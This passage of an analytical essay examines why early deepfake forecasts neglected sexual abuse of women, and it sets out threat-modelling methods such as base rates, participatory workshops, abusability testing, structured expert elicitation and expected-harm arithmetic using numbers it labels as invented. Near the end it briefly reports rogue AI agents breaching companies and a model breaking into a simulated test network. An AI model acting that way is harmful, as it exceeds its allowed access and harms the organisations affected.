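Research on smart-home security tests the claim that experts neglected private abuse only because their job was to protect states. *Safe at Home* (Slupska, 2019) reviewed forty papers analysing the security of connected household devices. Violence by a partner was almost entirely absent from the papers' threat models, even though the researchers were studying the home.

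Hutchings explains in *Technology facilitated abuse and the security paradox* that computer security protects systems from unauthorised users, but an abusive partner is often the administrator, who set up the cameras and holds the password. Researchers trained to look for intruders will miss him. They can have this habit without any hostility to women, though feminist scholars can fairly ask whose safety the field had in mind when the habit formed.

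The same blind spot could affect deepfake forecasts, though Slupska's papers were not about deepfakes. A forecaster who pictures a foreign agent or a hacker will not think of a boy who copies a photo from a classmate's Instagram account without breaking into anything.

### Grok, fraud and election laws

The Grok affair counts against a strong version of the gender explanation. Even allowing for newer laws, officials' quick response showed that they were willing to act on sexual harm to ordinary women once it was public and they could hold a known company responsible.

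Social amplification does not easily explain the concern about fraud. A call in a cloned voice is private and its victims are usually not well known, yet the experts at University College London's workshop ranked impersonation first. Police and companies attended the workshop, but no victims' group did. Having an institution to speak for the victims may matter as much as how dramatic the threat is.

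The laws are mixed evidence. When twenty states had election deepfake laws, the R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process* found that nearly all of them protected candidates and campaigns but did not cover fakes about the voting process. A fake notice that a polling station has closed could do more damage than an insulting video. This emphasis on prominent targets fits social amplification, but legislators are also candidates and may have been protecting themselves. More states passed laws on sexual deepfakes than on election deepfakes, and the US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act unanimously, according to the Democratic Women's Caucus. So even if legislators discounted harm to women, they still passed laws against it, though late.

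### What SARF adds

SARF is most useful for finding where a warning got lost. The Seoul complaints went no further than the police, while Cole's report reached security researchers, who mostly dropped its point about women. Saying only that society ignored the abuse would hide this difference.

The framework also includes the effect of publicity on the evidence, as when South Korean victims came forward after the newspaper reports. None of the other explanations covers this effect, and a forecaster who ignores it will take victims' silence to mean that little abuse is happening.

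In other places SARF only redescribes what happened. The Swift images were "amplified" and the early videos of Gal Gadot were "attenuated", but those words don't explain why two famous women got such different responses. SARF also allows values to affect how each institution treats a signal, so it can accommodate rivals such as the gender explanation, which makes SARF hard to refute.

The visibility explanation becomes testable if it is stated as a definite claim, for instance that officials respond faster to sexual deepfakes that outsiders can see than to equally harmful ones they can't. The Swift and Grok cases support that claim when compared with the Gadot case and the nudify apps. The claim can't be extended to every harm, because experts took fraud seriously even though it is largely invisible.

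### The combination that accounts for most

Demand and cost best explain where the harm grew. Cheap tools removed an obstacle for people who wanted sexual images of women they knew, but helped people who wanted to deceive voters much less. Gender is part of this explanation because the demand was overwhelmingly for images of women.

The best explanation for where attention went changes over time. Reasonable priorities explain much of the forecasting in 2018, when security specialists were writing about a technology a few months old. They never explained the neglect of women politicians, and they explain less after October 2019, when Deeptrace published its count. From then on, visibility best explains the timing. The abuse continued for years, and officials acted when a mother's video, a newspaper investigation or a flood of public images brought it to their attention.

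Visibility and demand together explain most of the gap, but not all of it. Neither explains why police in Seoul set aside complaints that victims brought to them directly, or why people studying attacks on candidates overlooked a common form of attack on women candidates. The Telegram users' anonymity partly explains the police failure, and the habit of looking for deception partly explains the oversight about women candidates. A plausible reason for the rest is that people discounted harm to women. No study has measured these causes against one another, so their relative weight is a judgement.

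## How threat modelling can correct for salience

Changing the forecasting procedure is a more promising way to correct salience bias than relying on forecasters' resolve to be fair, because they don't notice the dangers that never come to mind. Methods from computer security, conservation biology and research on domestic violence change where an analysis starts, who takes part and how people record their estimates, though the evidence for these methods is uneven.

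### Starting from motives and costs

Analysts who begin with what a technology can do, then imagine its worst use, tend to think of dramatic events. They can instead begin by listing the people who already want to do a particular kind of harm, then find out what holds most of them back (money, skill, fear of being caught or lack of an audience) and estimate how much of that obstacle the new tool removes. Evidence that people want to do this harm has to come from before the tool existed.

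In 2018 this exercise would have pointed to sexual deepfakes, because the new tools supplied the skill that most people who wanted to make fake nudes lacked. People hoping to deceive voters lacked a receptive audience, and the tools did not provide one. An analyst could have reached this conclusion without deciding which harm was worse.

In *Stop framing deepfake harassment of women as a social problem*, Squire (2026), a researcher at the security company F-Secure, extends this approach to the businesses behind the abuser. Squire argues that the abuser depends on AI tools he probably didn't develop, sites that make money from the images and networks that resist takedowns, so security teams should study the makers of sexual deepfakes as closely as they study ransomware gangs. This is an opinion piece, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that one company served most of the nudify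 sites it studied, which supports the argument. A team that works this way could still end up counting the servers it shut down without checking whether fewer people became victims.

A larger limitation of starting from motives is that analysts consider only people who want to do harm, so they would have missed the chatbot cases, in which the alleged harm came from ordinary use.

### Base rates from hotlines and surveys

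Threat modellers can correct for vividness by using base rates, which rely on counts rather than the cases people remember. Incident databases are a poor source on their own because they reflect what the press prefers to cover. Allaham and colleagues advise risk assessors who use news coverage to account for how it varies by country and by the outlet's politics. Hotline reports and surveys depend less on what editors find interesting.

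The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, according to a British government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The factsheet puts the increase at 26,385%, which implies that the foundation found 13 in 2024. The foundation also announced that it found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (IWF, 2026). In the United States, reports of such material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children rose from 67,000 in 2024 to more than 1.5 million in 2025, according to WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*.

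These counts are good early warnings but poor measures of growth. A hotline's findings depend on how many analysts it employs and where they look, and reports can multiply when one large company starts scanning its files. Reports to the American center rose about 22-fold in a year, but the abuse may have grown much less, or more. Helplines have the advantage of counting people instead of files, but they miss everyone too ashamed to call.

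Repeated surveys of possible victims are better for measuring change. Every year or two, researchers ask the same question, covering the same length of time, and choose respondents in the same way. If embarrassment hides a similar share of cases each time, the trend can be accurate even though the surveys undercount cases. Thorn's 2023 and 2025 surveys can't provide a trend for deepfake nudes because the first asked about classmates who made them and the second asked about being a victim.

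UNICEF's question about the past year would be worth repeating, but with larger samples. If 4% of 1,000 children in a country reported sexual deepfakes of themselves one year and 5% of another 1,000 did so the next, the difference could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 4% to 5%, researchers would need to survey nearly 7,000 children each time. Even large companies struggle to measure how common a harm is. A researcher interviewed for *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice* (Usman, Zou and Zappala, 2025) said that nobody has a broad enough view of the internet to measure this for many kinds of abuse.

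### Threat modelling with people at risk

Counts can only cover harms that somebody has thought to count. To find the others, analysts can ask the people most exposed to them.

Levy and Schneier (2020), in *Privacy threats in intimate relationships*, explain what security experts miss when they picture every attacker as a stranger. Partners, relatives and friends know the answers to our security questions, can pick up our phones and can pressure us. Smart-home studies that anticipated 29 kinds of attacker and 100 kinds of threat still overlooked abusive partners. Much of Levy and Schneier's argument about privacy also applies to sexual deepfakes. A classmate has the victim's photos, knows which group chat will hurt most and needs no technical skill.

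Slupska, Dawson Duckworth and colleagues (2021), in *Participatory Threat Modelling*, tried having members of the public model the threats themselves. They ran eight workshops, some with partner groups such as Victims of Image Crime, for about 90 people in all. Participants described what they wanted to protect online and what made them feel threatened, got practical help with their security, and then discussed what should change. The researchers collected 419 written responses, recorded four focus groups and interviewed seven people afterwards.

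Participants mentioned stolen passwords and bank fraud, but they often worried more about their reputations and people they knew. One was more afraid of public shaming than of theft. Survivors of image-based abuse described former partners who had posted intimate images, strangers who kept resharing the links, and pornography sites that refused to remove anything. Conventional threat models cover little of this, and University College London's workshop on AI crime included no victims' group to raise it.

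The workshops show that this method brings up threats that experts leave out. Their results can't be used to estimate how common those threats are, because the participants chose to come and were mostly women, often well educated and already fairly comfortable with technology. Slupska and colleagues also acknowledge that participants did not help design the method and that many had too little time in a single session.

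The 23 researchers whom Usman and colleagues interviewed described other ways such work can fail. A partner organisation may expect findings that suit it. Bots and scammers answer online recruitment notices. When a group is hard to reach, researchers sometimes interview teachers or parents instead of children, but children may tell those adults little about sexual abuse. Findings about one group can be hard to apply to another, and findings rarely reach the teams that design products. One interviewee's group had published a paper recommending a matching feature based on gender. A major platform introduced something similar the next year, but the interviewee could not tell whether the paper had influenced it.

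People also can't report a danger they have never heard of. In 2017, for example, few teenagers could have described a nudify tool. Usman and colleagues therefore recommend combining participants' experience with researchers' expertise.

### Testing products for abuse before release

Slupska and Tanczer (2021), in *Threat Modeling Intimate Partner Violence*, adapt four questions that the security specialist Adam Shostack wrote for software developers:

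1. What are you building?
2. What can go wrong with it?
3. What should you do about that?
4. Did you do a decent job?

Slupska and Tanczer ask these questions about a product's "abusability", its capacity to be abused. They assume an attacker who uses the ordinary buttons and menus, often with a valid password. *Threat Me Right* (2025) explains that standard tools miss this person because they cover threats to the system, while an abuser may harm another user by using the system exactly as its designers intended. Brown, Harkin and Tanczer have since analysed the abusability of smart devices in the home in *Safeguarding the “Internet of Things” for Victim-Survivors of Domestic and Family Violence* (2025).

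Grok's photo-editing feature on X was designed to let users alter a person's photo by replying to it. One obvious misuse was that a stranger could undress the person pictured, underneath that person's own post. The company could have blocked edits to photos posted by someone else, or required the poster's permission. It could then have checked a random sample of images in the first hours, much as AI Forensics did from outside the company a few days later. These steps look easier in hindsight than they were, but nudify tools had been on the market for more than six years.

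Slupska (2021), in *Security Through Care*, answers the fourth question by monitoring products for abuse after release to see whether the threat model was right. *Your generative AI product is evolving fast*, an article by the Tech Coalition, an industry child-safety group, suggests that most growing generative AI companies probably have a product that people could misuse in unintended ways, and that these companies might not know if it happened.

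Testing can fail even when a company takes it seriously. Testers try only the abuses they think of. Some features help victims as well as abusers. For example, a home camera lets a controlling partner spy but can also help a frightened partner feel safer. Companies may also respond to what they find by adding privacy settings, which leaves people already under stress to protect themselves.

The law can also hinder testing. In Hanson (2025), *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, a British Home Office minister explained that companies faced a legal bar, or serious legal risk, if they tested whether an AI model could produce child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images. They could not find out where their safeguards failed without risking committing an offence. Investigators can avoid part of the problem for adult images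 by using fictional people, as the Tech Transparency Project did with nudify apps. That does not solve it for children, because a synthetic abuse image can itself be illegal.

Researchers at MIT and Thorn have found a partial solution to this. People often specialise an image model by attaching a small file of adjustments called a LoRA adaptor. The researchers feed random data into the adapted model and measure how the adaptor changes its internal calculations, stopping before the model produces a picture. In tests, they identified every model specialised for child abuse material. A website that hosts models could use this method to screen uploads. But the method looks for deliberate specialisation, so it would not reveal whether a general-purpose tool such as Grok will produce sexual images on request.

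### Private estimates before discussion

When experts rate dangers together, the first vivid example or the most senior speaker can sway everyone's ratings in the same direction. The delegates at University College London worked in small groups to place crimes on a grid, so this could have happened there.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is designed to limit the effect of salience. Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* describes the steps. Organisers recruit a diverse group, whose members study the question separately and each give a private, anonymous estimate. The organisers combine these estimates and show people how their answers compare. A facilitator then leads a discussion. Afterwards, everyone gives a second anonymous estimate, and the organisers combine these into the final result.

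Researchers have tested the protocol on questions whose answers later became known. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, used it to forecast geopolitical events and found that it performed well. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, had 76 people in eight groups estimate 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, then compared the estimates with what happened. Discussion could lead experts to make the same error, but *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* reports that it reduced their independence only modestly, and that gains in group accuracy made up for the loss.

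This evidence is better than the evidence for most of the other methods, though it comes from different subjects. Forecasts about reef events and geopolitics can be checked before a study ends, while many AI harms are harder to define and slower to appear. Private estimates also help little if everyone in the group has read the same headlines. If 26 security experts had each privately assessed deepfakes in 2018, most might still have thought of heads of state. Recruiting people with different experience matters at least as much as anonymity.

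### Forecasts with dates and scores

A forecast can be checked if it has a probability, a deadline, a threshold and a named source for the result. The 2018 bet on political deepfakes had most of these. A forecaster today might estimate the probability that UNICEF's next survey will find a country where at least 5% of children report sexual deepfakes of themselves, and the probability that a court will annul a national election because of a deepfake before 2029. Listing the questions also shows whether forecasters have left out the less dramatic harm.

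Researchers often grade such forecasts with the Brier score:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who gave the 2018 scandal a 50% chance would have scored 0.25, and someone who gave it 5% would have scored 0.0025. Averaged over many questions, the scores show whose judgement deserves more weight.

Scoring works much less well for rare disasters. If a disaster does not happen, a forecaster who gave it a 2% chance scores 0.0004 and one who gave it 0.1% scores 0.000001. Both scores are excellent and nearly identical, even though the first forecaster thought the disaster was twenty times as likely. Scoring can also reintroduce salience bias, because people tend to pick questions that a news story will settle, and news stories are a poor guide to what happens in private group chats.

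### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose an organisation has to rank a nudify tool against an election deepfake. All the numbers here are invented. Let one unit be the harm of ruining one person's life for a year. The tool has a 95% chance of harming 500,000 people, at an average of 0.05 units each, or about 18 ruined days. Its expected harm is:

0.95 × 500,000 × 0.05 = 23,750 units

The election deepfake has a 2% chance of success. To rank equal with the tool, a success would have to cause:

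23,750 ÷ 0.02 = 1,187,500 units

In a country of 50 million people, that is almost nine ruined days per person. Some stolen elections could do that much damage, for instance if the winner ended democracy or started a war, but a change from one moderate party to another almost certainly would not.

The table shows how much harm a successful election deepfake would have to cause to equal the tool, under different assumptions.

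| Chance that the election deepfake succeeds | Nudify victims lose 0.01 units each | 0.05 units each | 0.2 units each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,750,000 | 23,750,000 | 95,000,000 |
| 2% | 237,500 | 1,187,500 | 4,750,000 |
| 10% | 47,500 | 237,500 | 950,000 |

The required harm varies by a factor of 2,000 across the table, but much smaller changes can reverse the ranking. If the organisation decides that a successful election deepfake would cause 1 million units of harm, its expected harm at a 2% chance is 20,000 units and the tool ranks first. At 3% it is 30,000 units and the deepfake ranks first, yet nobody can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 3% one. The deepfake also ranks first if its chance stays at 2% but the average harm to each victim of the tool falls from 0.05 units to 0.04, which lowers the tool's total to 19,000.

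The calculation therefore can't settle close cases. It is still useful because people have to state their estimates of the probability and the damage, which makes it easy to spot a ranking that depends on an absurd value for either.

### Ranking by what more work would prevent

For an organisation with a month of staff time to spend, the better danger to work on is the one where that month would prevent more harm, which is not always the larger danger.

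Suppose the tool's expected harm is still 23,750 units, and an election deepfake has a 2% chance of succeeding and would cause 400,000 units of harm if it did. The deepfake's expected harm is then 8,000 units, about a third of the tool's. A month spent persuading payment companies to refuse nudify services would reduce the tool's harm by 4%, or 950 units. A month spent setting up a hotline between election officials, broadcasters and platforms for the last days of a campaign would cut the deepfake's chance of success from 2% to 1.5%, which prevents 0.005 × 400,000 = 2,000 units of expected harm. The hotline should therefore come first, even though the deepfake is the smaller danger.

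Once the hotline exists, the order may reverse. A second month of election work might lower the chance only from 1.5% to 1.45%, which would prevent 200 units and make the payment companies the better target. When many people already work on a danger, they have often used the easiest remedies, while a neglected danger may still have several left. In the nudify trade, a few large suppliers serve many sites, so one successful negotiation with a supplier could affect dozens of sites.

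This method can go wrong because people know even less about the effects of a remedy than about the size of a danger. Nudify sites may find new payment companies within a week, in which case the 4% estimate was too high. Organisations can also favour remedies with results that are easy to count, such as apps removed from a store. They should check the estimate against victim surveys after the work is done, and lower it if nothing has changed.

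### Separate budgets for frequent harms and tail risks

The main objection to this counting is that an unprecedented disaster has no base rate. For example, nothing in the record of earlier models indicated that GPT-6.2 Astra would break into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network.

Years without a disaster are also weaker evidence of low risk than they seem. If a deepfake had a 2% chance of deciding each national election, and elections were independent of one another, the chance that deepfakes decided none of 50 elections would still be more than one in three. Forecasters would need to see about 150 elections without a case before the 2% estimate looked implausible, and they would have to be able to recognise a case when it happened. A disaster with a 0.1% chance each year would probably not happen in a given century.

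Putting such a disaster on the same list as everyday abuse does not work well either. Suppose a faked military order could start a war that causes 50 million units of harm. At a yearly chance of 0.001%, its expected harm is 500 units, far less than the invented nudify tool's. At 0.1%, it is 50,000 units, about twice the tool's. No available evidence can distinguish those two probabilities, yet the choice between them decides where all the money goes if both threats are on a single list.

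A sensible approach is to start by dividing the money into separate budgets for frequent harms and tail risks. The organisation ranks frequent harms by how much harm more work would prevent, using surveys and hotline data. For tail risks, it relies on private expert estimates, tests of what AI models can do and early signs of danger. Separate budgets prevent the organisation from taking money from schoolgirls who already need help because another scenario is frightening, or from ending its preparation for a catastrophe after a few quiet years.

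Someone still has to choose the split between the budgets for frequent harms and tail risks, which requires a cruder version of the comparison that separate budgets were meant to avoid. Someone with a weak case may also call a danger a tail risk to avoid having to provide evidence. To prevent this, an organisation could require a plausible chain of events, a rough range of probabilities, a list of warning signs and a review date for each tail risk. Ordinary election deepfakes would now belong in the frequent-harm budget, since several years of elections provide a record of them, while a faked order during a nuclear crisis would stay in the tail-risk budget.

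No trial has compared this division with a single list, so the case for it rests on argument. But it fits the explanation that the early forecasts reflected reasonable priorities, since it lets security experts keep working on threats to states without setting priorities for everyone else.

### Comparing a violated person with a damaged institution

The invented example measured both harms in one unit, which is hard to do for real cases. A fake nude violates a particular person, while a fake that decides an election damages an institution and may hurt each citizen only slightly.

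*Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) sorts the harms from AI images of real people into seven groups by their nature. One fake nude can cause both sexual and reputational harm. A list like this helps analysts avoid leaving out types of harm, but it doesn't assign weights to them. It also involves moral choices. Bariach and colleagues hold that most of these harms arise only when somebody distributes an image, while the philosophers whom Mahr cites think it is wrong to make one without consent.

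Analysts can make the harms of political deepfakes and intimate-image abuse more comparable by tracing damage to institutions through to the people it hurts, such as citizens who suffer under a government that should have lost. Measuring suffering captures much of the harm in both cases, but it misses wrongs that cause no suffering. Voters have been cheated even if the wrong winner governs well, and a woman has been wronged by a fake nude that she never learns about.

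Researchers could also ask people how many victims of fake nudes would be as bad as one stolen mayoral election. They should put the question to victims, election officials and a sample of the public, and publish the range of answers. The answers would be rough, because people are often inconsistent in such comparisons and tend to respond weakly to large numbers, but they would still improve on the judgement of whoever writes the threat model.

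Analysts often don't need exact weights for different harms. If one danger ranks first under every weighting that anyone seriously defends, they can put it first without settling the disagreement. When the ranking depends on the weights, they should publish the break-even figure, such as nine ruined days for every inhabitant, so that readers can judge it for themselves. Some cases involve both personal and political harm. The sexual deepfakes that helped drive Sabrina Javellana from office in Florida harmed her and also deprived voters of a candidate, and an analysis that counts only one of these harms will rank the abuse too low.

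### What developers and public bodies use now

Testing before release is the most established of these methods in official practice, though the best-known tests concern dramatic dangers. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced American models, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release, but it reversed that request in October, according to a Telegraph story relayed in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

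The leading developers already partly separate extreme dangers from everyday ones by covering the first in their safety frameworks and the second in their usage policies. But having separate rules does not guarantee staff or money to address everyday abuse.

Public bodies have begun to collect some base rates. The FBI now counts complaints that mention AI separately, and the Hong Kong police count deepfake fraud. For sexual deepfakes, much of the best data comes from charities and UNICEF. Universities and support groups still do most of the threat modelling with victims, such as at Cornell Tech's Clinic to End Tech Abuse, where researchers help survivors of partner violence. The main tests of structured elicitation described here come from geopolitics and conservation. The best-known AI rankings, from University College London and the World Economic Forum, did not give dated probabilities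 that anyone could score.

Britain has started to remove the legal obstacle to testing whether AI models can produce sexual abuse imagery. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers create a legal defence for authorised testers who check whether a model produces child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. Ministers must make the regulations and authorise each organisation before the defence protects its testers.
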